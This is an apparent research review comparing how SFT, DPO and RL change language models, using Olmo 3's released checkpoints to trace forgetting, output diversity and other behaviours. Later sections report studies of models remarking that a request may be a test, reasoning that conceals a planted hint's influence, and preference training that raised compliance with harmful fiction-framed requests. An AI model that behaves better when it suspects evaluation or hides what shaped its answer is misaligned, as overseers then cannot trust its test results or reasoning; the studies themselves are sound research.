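But SFT's learning rate was 50 times GRPO's (0.00005 against 0.000001). Rajani and colleagues acknowledge this confound and tried raising GRPO's rate, but training became unstable and the model ended up worse than it started. The branches also learned from different authors' text, so the experiment can't show which difference made SFT move the model further.

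*RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) proposes that the cause is on-policy data. Suppose a hypothetical model solves a problem by algebra 30% of the time, by listing cases 10% of the time, and gets it wrong 60% of the time. If training keeps the correct answers in their existing proportions, the model will use algebra 75% of the time and list cases 25%. The divergence of this new distribution from the old one is ln(1/0.4), or 0.92. Imitating a teacher that always lists cases would also make the model perfectly accurate, but the divergence would be ln(1/0.1), or 2.30. The paper proves that keeping the model's own correct answers gives the smallest such divergence of any fully correct distribution.

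To test whether on-policy data or wrong answers mattered more, the researchers compared four objectives on science questions:

| | Correct answers only | Correct and wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed answers from elsewhere | SFT | SimPO |
| Fresh answers from the model | 1–0 REINFORCE | GRPO |

SimPO trains on pairs of better and worse answers, and 1–0 REINFORCE gives correct answers a weight of one and wrong answers zero. The two methods in the bottom row reached the same accuracy as those in the top row with much less divergence and preserved more of the model's earlier abilities. Learning from wrong answers made little difference.

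Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion in *Retaining by Doing*, using Llama and Qwen models of up to 8 billion parameters. When they trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on MMLU questions, SFT on a teacher's answers added 9.4 points on MMLU but lowered the average on other tasks by 14.6. GRPO added 8.4 and lowered the average by only 0.2. Removing GRPO's penalty on drift rarely changed this pattern.

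When they trained Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on MMLU questions, the SFT branch that used the starting model's own correct answers lost 34.6 points on other tasks, compared with 28.9 for SFT on a teacher's answers and 0.3 for GRPO. This result is harder to reconcile with the simple example, because training on the model's own answers should have kept the branch close to the starting model. The proof describes the ideal distribution, but the SFT branch trained repeatedly on at most five saved answers per question and may have learned the details of those particular answers. Drawing new answers at the start of each epoch removed most of the forgetting.

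Training text doesn't have to come from the current model to preserve earlier abilities. In Shenfeld and colleagues' experiments, SFT on an RL-trained model's answers preserved them as well as RL did. On-policy sampling therefore seems to be one way to get training text close to what the model already writes. Chen and colleagues' simulations suggest a limit, since RL began to cause forgetting when the new behaviour was far from anything in the starting distribution.

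Every successful on-policy branch used the reward to choose or weight the answers, so these results don't make the reward irrelevant. Chaudhry's random-reward branch also trained on its own fresh answers, but it got much worse at the task. The evidence favours on-policy data over negative examples or a drift penalty as the reason useful RL moves models less, but it doesn't show that on-policy data is enough by itself.

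Researchers disagree more about whether divergence predicts forgetting. Shenfeld and colleagues found that divergence on the new task explained 96% of the variance in forgetting in a small image classifier and 71% in language models. Chen and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.52, which means a straight-line fit would explain about 27% of the variance. They pooled tasks whose divergences ranged from 0.4 to more than 1,200, which may have weakened the correlation. But they found exceptions within a single task too. When Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct was trained on MMLU, own-answer SFT produced about a third of the divergence of teacher SFT (3.0 against 9.2) but slightly more forgetting (14.0 points against 11.9).

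Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, report that an RL model forgot less than an SFT model even though it diverged more from the base model. The RL model also kept about 68% of the attention heads that the base model used for the task, compared with 52% for the SFT model. However, according to their methods section, RL training continued from the SFT model, so the two models are successive stages rather than matched branches. They also measured divergence on the old tasks, whereas Shenfeld and colleagues' claim is about divergence on the new task.

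### Comparing updates of different sizes

If SFT changes a model much more than RL does, many measurements will differ between the two branches, including probe directions, activations and scores on unrelated tests. A short SFT run and a long one might differ in the same ways. Researchers therefore need to match the size of the change, or at least report it, before they attribute a difference to the training method.

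An invented example shows how the choice of comparison affects the conclusion:

| Checkpoint | Divergence from start | New task | Old tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0 | 40 | 70 |
| SFT, early | 0.05 | 44 | 69 |
| SFT, final | 0.40 | 60 | 58 |
| RL, final | 0.05 | 60 | 69 |

At equal accuracy on the new task, the RL model scores 11 points higher on old tasks than the final SFT model, so a developer should prefer RL. At equal divergence, the RL model and the early SFT model have forgotten the same amount. That suggests RL preserves old abilities because it causes less divergence, not because a given amount of divergence does less harm. At that divergence, RL had also gained 20 points on the new task, while SFT had gained 4.

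Saving many checkpoints makes both comparisons possible. But an early SFT checkpoint may be only half trained, so it is better to plot the whole curve for each method than to rely on one matched pair. Another option is to limit the drift during SFT. *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment* (2026) describes the usual way to do this:

loss = SFT loss + β × average KL(current model‖starting model)

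An experimenter can adjust β until the SFT branch ends at the same KL divergence as the RL branch, measuring both in the same direction and on the same test text. Distance between weights is a poor substitute for KL when studying forgetting. In Shenfeld and colleagues' image classifier, three measures of weight change explained only 34% to 58% of the variance in forgetting.

In *Mitigating Forgetting Between Supervised and Reinforcement Learning Yields Stronger Reasoners*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained one branch by SFT and another by RL, using the same learning rate and amount of data, then undid a random half of the weight changes in each. The RL model's average score on six tests fell from 35.5 to 29.9, while the SFT model's fell only from 29.3 to 28.4. When they instead dropped a random half of each gradient during training, the RL model lost 4.23 points and the SFT model lost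 0.7. They concluded that SFT makes redundant updates, while RL makes few unnecessary ones, but the size of the updates could also explain the result.

However, SFT had changed the weights much more in every layer. Cancelling a random half of the changes leaves the model about half as far in the original direction, with some random noise added. If SFT had gone further than it needed to, half the distance would be enough. The SFT score rose slightly, to 29.6, when the researchers cancelled a tenth of the changes. A useful control would double the surviving changes to keep the average movement the same. Another would halve every change without cancelling any.

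The size of an update can even affect which weights appear to change. Some researchers have reported that RL alters only a small share of a model's weights, but Shenfeld and colleagues traced this in their own runs to bfloat16, a low-precision number format. Near 0.01, bfloat16 numbers are about 0.00006 apart, so rounding discards any change smaller than about 0.00003. A typical optimiser changes a weight by roughly the learning rate at each step. At the two rates in *Scalpel vs. Hammer*, an SFT step of 0.00005 would change a weight near 0.01, but an RL step of 0.000001 would be lost to rounding unless the software kept a more precise copy of the weight. When Shenfeld and colleagues used 32-bit numbers, RL performed identically and its changes were no longer limited to a small share of the weights.

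When the sizes do match, the contrast between SFT and RL may be small. *GRRR* (2026) compared eight pairs of models that shared a base. For one pair, built on Qwen3-14B, the developers had controlled the data and compute for SFT and RL. The two updates were about the same size and rotated the weight matrices almost identically, with a cosine similarity of 0.98. The paper concludes that data and scale matter more than the choice between SFT and RL. But a similarity this high is surprising for separate training runs. It would also appear if both models had started from a later checkpoint than the one used as the base, so the starting weights are worth checking.

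### Re-running one stage

Matched branches can also test a pattern seen in released checkpoints. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) studied whether models can detect interference with their own activations. The researchers added a vector for a concept, such as bread, and asked the model whether it noticed an injected thought. Among the released stages of Olmo 3.1 32B, the DPO checkpoint was the first to detect injections without making frequent false claims. That could be due to the DPO method, the text of its data, or more training.

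To find out, the researchers returned to the SFT checkpoint and trained it with LoRA on 5,000 of the preference pairs, changing one ingredient at a time. The score is the detection rate minus the rate of false claims, in percentage points:

| Training from the SFT checkpoint | Score |
|---|---|
| None | −11.5 |
| Standard DPO | +14.4 |
| DPO without the reference model | +12.8 |
| SFT on the preferred responses | −13.5 |
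| SFT on the preferred responses, with a KL penalty | −15.6 |
| DPO with the preferences shuffled | +0.6 |
| DPO with the preferences reversed | −21.8 |

Running DPO again reproduced the ability and exceeded the released DPO checkpoint's score of +9.8. SFT on the preferred responses did not reproduce it, so neither that text nor extra training was enough. The KL penalty didn't help either, so DPO is unlikely to have worked by keeping the model close to its starting point. The contrast between preferred and rejected responses seems to be what matters. DPO applied directly to the base model also gave a positive score (+8.4), so the earlier SFT stage wasn't necessary.

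This is much stronger evidence than the order of the released checkpoints, and it prevents us from wrongly attributing the ability to the later RL stage. But none of these conditions replaced DPO with RL, so they show that DPO can produce the ability but don't show whether RL from the same SFT checkpoint could too.

Ai2 (2026), the developer of Olmo, reports that Olmo's preference stage improved the model's general abilities but also made it more likely to comply with harmful requests, for example when they were framed as fiction. Goodfire, an interpretability company, traced part of this change to preference pairs in which the preferred response complied and the rejected one discouraged compliance. It then tested targeted changes to the data and compared the results with the official checkpoints. Ai2 gives no figures for how much these changes helped.

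Goodfire's method also predicts which behaviours a preference dataset will strengthen before a full training run. One of these, which nobody had thought to test, was a greater willingness to write fan fiction in which characters pass gas in a pond and kill the fish. Tracing a behaviour to individual examples would be harder for an RL stage, because removing a question also changes the model's later training data.

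## Following a behaviour through openly released training stages

Training matched branches takes more computing power than most outside researchers have. But when a developer publishes the final checkpoint from every stage, anyone who can run the model can measure the differences between stages. Several groups have done this with Olmo 3, whose release covers every stage from pretraining to RL.

### What Olmo 3 releases and how its lines branch

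The Allen Institute published Olmo 3's pretraining text, the datasets for each post-training stage, the training and evaluation code, the training logs and the checkpoints. The checkpoints include one from the end of each stage and some from partway through pretraining, SFT and RL.

Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, describe three lines of 7-billion-parameter models that descend from one base:

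- Base → Think-SFT → Think-DPO → Think
- Base → Think-SFT → Instruct-SFT → Instruct-DPO → Instruct
- Base → RL-Zero

Think models write out their reasoning before answering, while Instruct models answer directly. Think-SFT is the checkpoint trained on reasoning by QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1.

Instruct-SFT started from Think-SFT rather than the base model, and trained on about 2.2 million examples with the reasoning removed. Comparing the base model with Instruct-SFT therefore measures the combined effect of two rounds of SFT on very different data.

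The released checkpoints were also selected for their performance, so their gains may be larger than those of a typical run. For the 32-billion-parameter model, Ettinger and colleagues tried four learning rates in SFT and several in DPO, then merged and compared checkpoints before the next stage. They later extended their best RL run to make Olmo 3.1 Think.

Other families besides Olmo 3 have public training data. Ettinger and colleagues also list Apertus, Stanford's Marin, and the LLM360 project's K2-V2 as fully open. K2-V2 looks like the best family for checking whether findings about Olmo's reasoning hold elsewhere, because its 70-billion-parameter instruct model scores 78.4 on the 2024 AIME, close to Olmo 3.1 Think's 80.6, while Apertus's instruct model scores 0.3.

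### Where the answers lose their diversity

Post-trained models tend to give similar answers when asked the same question repeatedly. To find out which stage causes this, Karouzos and colleagues tested 13 checkpoints: the base model, three each from the Think and Instruct lines, and six RL-Zero models. They sampled 16 answers to each prompt across 15 tasks, including mathematics, programming, summarisation and story writing. They removed the Think models' reasoning first, so the results apply only to the final answers.

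Their main measure converts each answer into a vector that represents its meaning. It then takes the cosine similarity of every pair of answers (120 pairs for 16 answers) and subtracts the average from 1. A score of 0 means that all the answers have the same meaning. The base model averaged 0.32, the final Think model 0.12 and the final Instruct model 0.11. The table gives the change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's diversity:

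| Line | SFT | DPO | RL | Diversity kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | No SFT | No DPO | −7 | 93% |

In the Think line, diversity fell during SFT and rose slightly during RL. A researcher with only the base and final Think models would find a 62% loss of diversity and might well blame RL, because Think is a reasoning model trained by RL, and RL is known to concentrate a model on a few successful answers. In the Instruct line, RL reduced diversity, but it accounts for only 5 of the 66 points lost.

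The Instruct line's 38-point loss of diversity at SFT is measured from the base model, but Instruct-SFT was trained from Think-SFT. Diversity fell 62 points from the base model to Think-SFT, then rose 24 points in the second round of SFT, which produced Instruct-SFT, so SFT does not always reduce diversity.

Karouzos and colleagues think the difference comes from the data. The Think-SFT data comes from two teacher models, and the Instruct-SFT data from a wider range of sources, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1. But any further training might restore some variety to a model that has lost most of it. Fine-tuning the base model directly on the Instruct data would show how much of the gain comes from that data and how much from the starting point.

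Some of the lost diversity was in wrong answers. On GSM8K, diversity fell from 0.172 in the base model to 0.051 in Think over all answers, and from 0.135 to 0.050 over correct ones. The drop among correct answers is therefore about 70% of the overall drop (the paper gives 57–64% for mathematics). On HumanEval, it is less than 10%, so post-training there mostly eliminated wrong programs.

The base model solved 1.6% of HumanEval problems on a single attempt in this study, but Ettinger and colleagues report 49.1% with their own test setup. Many of the base model's varied programs may therefore have been failures caused by an unsuitable prompt. That would exaggerate the loss of variety at SFT, but it would not affect the DPO and RL comparisons, which don't involve the base model.

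RL-Zero's 93% should be treated with similar caution, because some of these models had barely improved on the tests. RL-Zero-Math solved about 49% of algebra problems, compared with 50% for the base model, and a model that has changed little will keep its diversity. The longer-trained Olmo 3.1 version of RL-Zero-Code is more informative. It solved 66.5% of HumanEval problems with a diversity of 0.439, slightly above the base model's 0.411. But its correct programs were less diverse than the base model's few correct ones (0.071 against 0.123).

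The researchers also tested whether writing out the reasoning makes Think's final answers more uniform. They began each response with an empty reasoning block, which made the model answer immediately, and concluded that diversity did not recover. Their scores support this for mathematics and questions about values. But on the three summarisation tasks, the final Think model's diversity roughly doubled, reaching 0.323 on one of them, close to the base model's 0.353. Some of this variety may have come from errors, since the summaries also got much worse, but the claim that the loss is entirely in the weights still seems too strong for summarisation.

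### Why RL had opposite effects in the two lines

Both lines used the same RL method, a variant of GRPO with no penalty on drift. Karouzos and colleagues suggest that the different starting points explain the opposite signs. Think had already lost so much diversity that RL had little left to remove. Without a drift penalty, the model could also return to rewarded kinds of answer that SFT and DPO had suppressed. Instruct still had some variety when RL began, and RL concentrated its answers on the most common successful approach.

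This is plausible, but the two lines began RL with fairly similar diversity, Think with 34% of the base model's and Instruct with 39%. Ettinger and colleagues also list separate RL datasets for the two lines, so differences in the questions could have contributed.

The Instruct average also depends heavily on one task. On GSM8K, RL removed 37% of the base model's diversity, but the median change across the 15 tasks was a loss of only 1%. Think's gain was more consistent, with diversity rising on 13 of the 15 tasks.

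Comparisons of consecutive stages also share a checkpoint, which can make two stages appear to cancel out. If the DPO checkpoint gives unusually uniform answers, DPO will appear to have reduced diversity and RL to have restored it. On six tasks, Think lost between 6 and 8 points during DPO and regained between 6 and 11 during RL. On GSM8K, Instruct showed the reverse pattern, gaining 21 points during DPO and then losing 37 during RL. These could be real reversals, but a peculiar DPO checkpoint in each line would produce the same pattern. Comparing the SFT checkpoint directly with the final model avoids this problem, but gives only the joint effect of DPO and RL, which was about zero for Think and a loss of 28 points for Instruct.

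Scores on MBPP, a set of programming problems, suggest that RL may also affect coverage differently in the two lines. RL raised single-attempt accuracy in both, from 40.6% to 44.1% for Think and from 32.9% to 37.8% for Instruct. But pass@16, the share of problems solved at least once in 16 attempts, rose from 52.8% to 58.0% for Think and stayed about the same for Instruct (53.6% and 53.2%). A study of the Instruct line alone would support the view that RL only makes a model more reliable on problems it could already solve, while a study of the Think line would count against it.

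### Remarks about being tested

Models sometimes mention in their reasoning that a request might be a test. This worries safety researchers because a model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in ordinary use. Bharadwaj and Kirk (2026), in *Tracing Eval-Awareness Emergence Through Training of OLMo 3*, measured how often the 32-billion-parameter Think line mentions this possibility at different points in training. They sampled eight answers to each of 444 prompts from five safety benchmarks, including plainly harmful requests, jailbreak attempts and tasks that would misuse an AI agent. A judge model flagged any reasoning that explicitly considered whether the model was being evaluated.

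At the end of pretraining, only about 1.2% of the model's reasoning contained such a remark. The rate was high throughout SFT, though it declined slightly during that stage. It fell sharply at the DPO checkpoint and rose again during RL. Between steps 50 and 2,300 of RL, the rate increased about 1.5-fold on average. It increased more, between 2- and 2.5-fold, on Fortress, which has more realistic prompts and produced the fewest remarks.

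The RL result is stronger than a single comparison between stages because Bharadwaj and Kirk measured ten checkpoints within the RL stage, and an unusual DPO checkpoint could not produce a rise from step 50 onwards. The rate rose unevenly, and its ups and downs mostly occurred at the same steps on all five benchmarks. Since the benchmarks use different prompts, this suggests that the model's general tendency to make such remarks fluctuated during training. The size of the measured increase therefore depends partly on which steps a researcher compares.

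Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, provide an independent check with different prompts and a different judge. They sampled three answers to each of 1,000 prompts from MASK, a test of honesty, and graded each answer from 0 (no sign of awareness) to 3 (adapting its behaviour to the test). The table gives the percentage of answers that scored above 0, nearly all of which were weak or ambiguous cases:

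| Checkpoint | 7 billion parameters | 32 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| After SFT | 3.7 | 3.4 |
| After DPO | 2.5 | 3.8 |
| After RL | 3.2 | 6.1 |

Both studies found a large rise at SFT and a further rise at RL. If the 3,000 answers per checkpoint are independent, the RL increase at 32 billion parameters is about four times its standard error. The increase at 7 billion parameters is less than twice its standard error and could be due to chance. The studies disagree about DPO at 32 billion parameters, where Bharadwaj and Kirk found a sharp fall and Heidari and colleagues found none. DPO may have reduced these remarks only on harmful requests, which make up most of Bharadwaj and Kirk's prompts.

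Heidari and colleagues also looked for a direction in the models' activations that separates evaluation prompts from ordinary conversation. The direction was already present in the base model, and SFT changed it substantially. The base model's direction had a cosine similarity to those in the later checkpoints of 0.72 at 7 billion parameters and 0.83 at 32 billion. Among the SFT, DPO and RL checkpoints, the similarity was at least 0.998. RL at 32 billion parameters therefore made the written remarks more common while barely moving this direction. RL may still have changed the mechanism behind the remarks, because the direction poorly predicted which answers would contain one.

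### Olmo 3 against Olmo 3.1

The clearest evidence that RL increases remarks about being tested comes from comparing Olmo 3 Think with Olmo 3.1 Think at 32 billion parameters. The two have the same base model, SFT, DPO and RL data, and Olmo 3.1 is the later checkpoint of the same RL run, after another 21 days of training on 224 GPUs. Goodfire and the UK's AI Security Institute found in *Verbalized Eval Awareness Inflates Measured Safety* that the rate of these remarks nearly doubled from Olmo 3 to Olmo 3.1, which led Bharadwaj and Kirk to do their study.

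Only the amount of RL differs between these two models, so neither the teachers' text nor DPO can directly explain the increase. They may still have made it possible, since the RL run started from a model that already made such remarks. The comparison also covers only the RL from step 750 to step 2,300, so it does not show what the first 750 steps did.

The two estimates don't quite match. If remarks nearly doubled after step 750 but rose only 1.5-fold between steps 50 and 2,300, they must have become rarer early in the run. That is possible, given how much the rate fluctuated. But the earlier study used about 19 benchmarks and Bharadwaj and Kirk used five, so the difference could also come from the prompts.

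An effect of this RL stage isn't necessarily an effect of RLVR. Ettinger and colleagues also trained on general chat and other tasks whose answers can't be checked automatically. Rewards for these tasks could encourage different reasoning from rewards for solving mathematics problems, and comparing Olmo 3 with Olmo 3.1 can't separate the effects of the two kinds of reward. Running the same measurement on the RL-Zero models, each trained with a narrower set of rewards, would be a useful start.

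It is less clear whether the remarks affect behaviour. The Goodfire study found that refusals of harmful requests were 3 to 18 percentage points more common in answers containing such a remark. But some prompts could cause both refusals and suspicion of a test, so Bharadwaj and Kirk compared answers to the same Fortress question with and without a remark. The gap in refusals seemed to grow during RL, but it varied so much between checkpoints that the trend is uncertain.

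### What the training data explains

Olmo 3's data is public, so Bharadwaj and Kirk could look for the remarks in the training text. They used the same judge on responses to 6,735 safety prompts that appear in both the SFT and DPO datasets. DeepSeek-R1 wrote the SFT responses, and 21% of them contained a remark about being tested. In the DPO data, the rate was 8% for the preferred responses, written by Qwen3-32B, and 1.6% for the rejected ones, written by Qwen3-0.6B.

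This makes imitation of R1 the most likely cause of the rise during SFT. R1's own RL training may have contributed, but we can't tell from the Olmo data where R1 acquired the habit. The evidence is also weakened by a mismatch in model size. The researchers analysed the datasets for the 7-billion-parameter models, but their behavioural results come from the 32-billion-parameter models, for which Ettinger and colleagues released separate versions of the datasets.

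The data is harder to reconcile with the fall at DPO, since the preferred responses contain more of these remarks than the rejected ones. Bharadwaj and Kirk suggest that the absolute rate matters. The preferred responses contain far fewer of these remarks than R1's responses do, so training on them could weaken the habit.

A commenter on their post objected that DPO doesn't work this way, because it learns from the difference between the two responses. Suppose the only thing training can change is the probability that a response contains a remark. A pair then has no effect if both responses contain one or if neither does. If remarks occur independently in the two responses, the pairs that matter are:

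- a remark only in the preferred response: 0.08 × 0.984 = 7.9% of pairs
- a remark only in the rejected response: 0.92 × 0.016 = 1.5% of pairs

Pairs that favour remarks would outnumber pairs that discourage them by about five to one, so DPO should make remarks more common than they were after SFT. The objection seems right for this simplified model, but a real model changes in many ways at once. The commenter suggested that remarks might be linked to other features that DPO discourages, or that the effect might depend on the prompt. For example, DPO could move the model away from R1's general style of reasoning and make remarks less common as a result, but nobody has yet shown that this happened.

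Another comment pointed to a note in the project's code repository that described one model judging the base model and another judging SFT and DPO. A change of judge could have created much of the apparent jump between the base model and SFT. One of the researchers replied that the note described an older version of the work and that the published results used gpt-5-mini as the judge throughout.

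It was also unclear what the judge should count. In some flagged passages, the model suspects the user of testing its limits, which is a reasonable response to a jailbreak attempt but different from suspecting that the whole situation is an evaluation. If RL made the model better at recognising jailbreaks, the measured rate could rise without any change in its suspicion of evaluations. Counting the two kinds of remark separately at each checkpoint would show whether this happened.

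Open data and code also let outsiders fill gaps between the released checkpoints. The first SFT checkpoint in Bharadwaj and Kirk's study came after 1,000 steps, when the rate was already high. *OLMo-3-32B SFT*, by cbai-eval-awareness, reruns the first 100 steps with the original data in the original order and saves a checkpoint every 25 steps. These checkpoints could show whether the model learns the behaviour almost immediately or only after many examples.

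### Judging sources and following hints

RL can also improve one skill while a closely related one hardly changes. In *Trust, but Don't Verify*, Pradhan and Goley (2026) gave models a workplace discussion in which four sources disagreed about a number, such as a company's customer retention rate, and asked for an estimate. They varied how one analyst supported a dissenting figure. The analyst described either a suitable method or an unsuitable one full of jargon, or gave impossible statistics, such as a confidence interval far too narrow for the sample.

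They measured how far the model's estimate moved from the other sources towards the analyst. If the others average 80%, the analyst reports 50% and the model answers 56%, the score is (56 − 80) / (50 − 80) = 0.8. The table shows how much higher this score was when the analyst's method was suitable rather than unsuitable, and when the statistics were valid rather than impossible:

| Olmo 3 checkpoint, 32 billion parameters | Suitable minus unsuitable method | Valid minus impossible statistics |
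|---|---|---|
| After SFT | 0.44 | 0.02 |
| After DPO | 0.39 | 0.02 |
| After RL (Olmo 3) | 0.53 | 0.05 |
| After more RL (Olmo 3.1) | 0.61 | 0.06 |

The paper describes the ability to distinguish methods as improving at every stage, but this ability fell slightly at DPO. Comparing the SFT checkpoint with Olmo 3.1 would therefore understate RL's contribution, since it shows a gain of 0.17 and RL added 0.22. The gain of 0.08 from Olmo 3 to Olmo 3.1 again comes only from more RL. RL improved the detection of impossible statistics much less, although Olmo 3.1 identified the impossible confidence interval 97% of the time when asked to review only the analyst's claim. Pradhan and Goley suggest that the training rewarded reasoning from given numbers and did little to encourage checking them.

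For other behaviours, RL seems to matter less than the earlier stages. Dhoot placed a wrong answer in the metadata of 100 multiple-choice questions and sampled 20 responses to each from four Olmo 3 checkpoints. The base model followed the hint about one time in ten. SFT nearly doubled that rate, DPO lowered it slightly, and RL lowered it a little further. Among responses that followed the hint, the reasoning concealed the hint's influence in 43% after SFT and more than 50% after DPO. RL made no meaningful difference to that share.

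The base model concealed the hint most often, but mainly because of a formatting problem. In 85% of these cases, it wrote extremely long text, often repeating the question without discussing the metadata. The reasoning became less honest from SFT onwards, but comparing only the base and final models would suggest that post-training made it more honest.

### Changes over the steps of one RL run

The RL-Zero line lets researchers follow RL step by step with no SFT or DPO before it. Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, tested Olmo-3-7B-RL-Zero-Code on a simple memory task. The prompt pairs several names with one-word tasks and then adds distracting text, after which the model must give the task for one of the names. With ten pairs, the model's accuracy fell from 0.590 to 0.510 over 2,400 steps of RL on programming problems.

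The researchers also trained probes, simple classifiers that predict the correct task from the model's activations. A probe tested on held-out prompts showed no clear trend during the same training. One interpretation is that the model still represented the right answer but became less likely to write it. If so, RL changed how the model uses information in its prompt, not whether it stores that information.

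The evidence for this is weak. With 300 trials per checkpoint, the 8-point fall in accuracy is only about two standard errors if the checkpoints are treated as independent samples. A probe result without a significant trend is also compatible with a modest loss of information. In a second comparison in the same paper, the accuracy of probes refitted at every checkpoint did fall, from 0.864 to 0.792.

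In that second comparison, the score of a probe fitted once on the base model and left unchanged fell further, from 0.864 to 0.714. Refitting the probe removed about half of this 15-point decline, so a researcher who monitored a model during RL with only the fixed probe would overestimate how much information had become unreadable. Heidari and colleagues' directions barely changed after SFT, so a fixed probe may work better in some settings, but each setting needs checking.

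Trends within a single run also need a stricter statistical test than they usually get. The fixed probe's accuracy fell at every measured checkpoint, and the paper reports a p-value of 0.0004. This matches the 2/5,040 chance that seven values in random order would only rise or only fall. But successive checkpoints of one run are not in random order, because each starts from the last. If accuracy drifted up or down at random over each of the six intervals, the chance of it moving in the same direction every time would be 2/64, or about 3%. The trend is still somewhat unlikely to be chance, but the evidence is much weaker than the reported p-value implies.

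Even a real trend would show only what happened in this RL run. Additional training of any kind might disturb a skill that the reward doesn't measure. A run with random rewards on the same programming problems would show how much of the decline depends on rewarding correct code.

### Limits of a single released pipeline

Olmo 3 has only one released run of each stage, so the run-to-run noise in these behaviours is unknown. Repeating just the extension from Olmo 3 to 3.1 would take about 113,000 GPU-hours, or roughly $226,000 at the $2 per GPU-hour that Ettinger and colleagues assume. Repeating a shorter stretch of RL at 7 billion parameters with several seeds would be cheaper and would at least show whether the remarks about testing usually increase.

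The order of the stages is also fixed. DPO always comes between SFT and RL in the Think and Instruct lines, so no released checkpoint shows the effect of applying RL directly to Think-SFT. This is a serious gap for the remarks about testing, because DPO had apparently reduced them before RL began. RL might have been restoring a habit that DPO had suppressed, in which case it might have added little without the DPO stage. Running RL from both the SFT and DPO checkpoints would test this. The introspection study described earlier did something similar when it reran DPO from the SFT checkpoint.

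The increase during RL is the hardest part to explain. The Allen Institute released the RL prompts but not the answers the model wrote during training, so Bharadwaj and Kirk could not repeat their analysis of the SFT and DPO data. A researcher could approximate the missing answers by sampling from the released RL checkpoints on the same prompts, then score them with the public code. If answers that mention a test tend to earn higher rewards than other answers to the same prompt, GRPO would directly reinforce mentions of a test. If they earn the same rewards, these mentions are more likely to have increased as a side effect of some other change, such as longer reasoning with more chances to mention a test.
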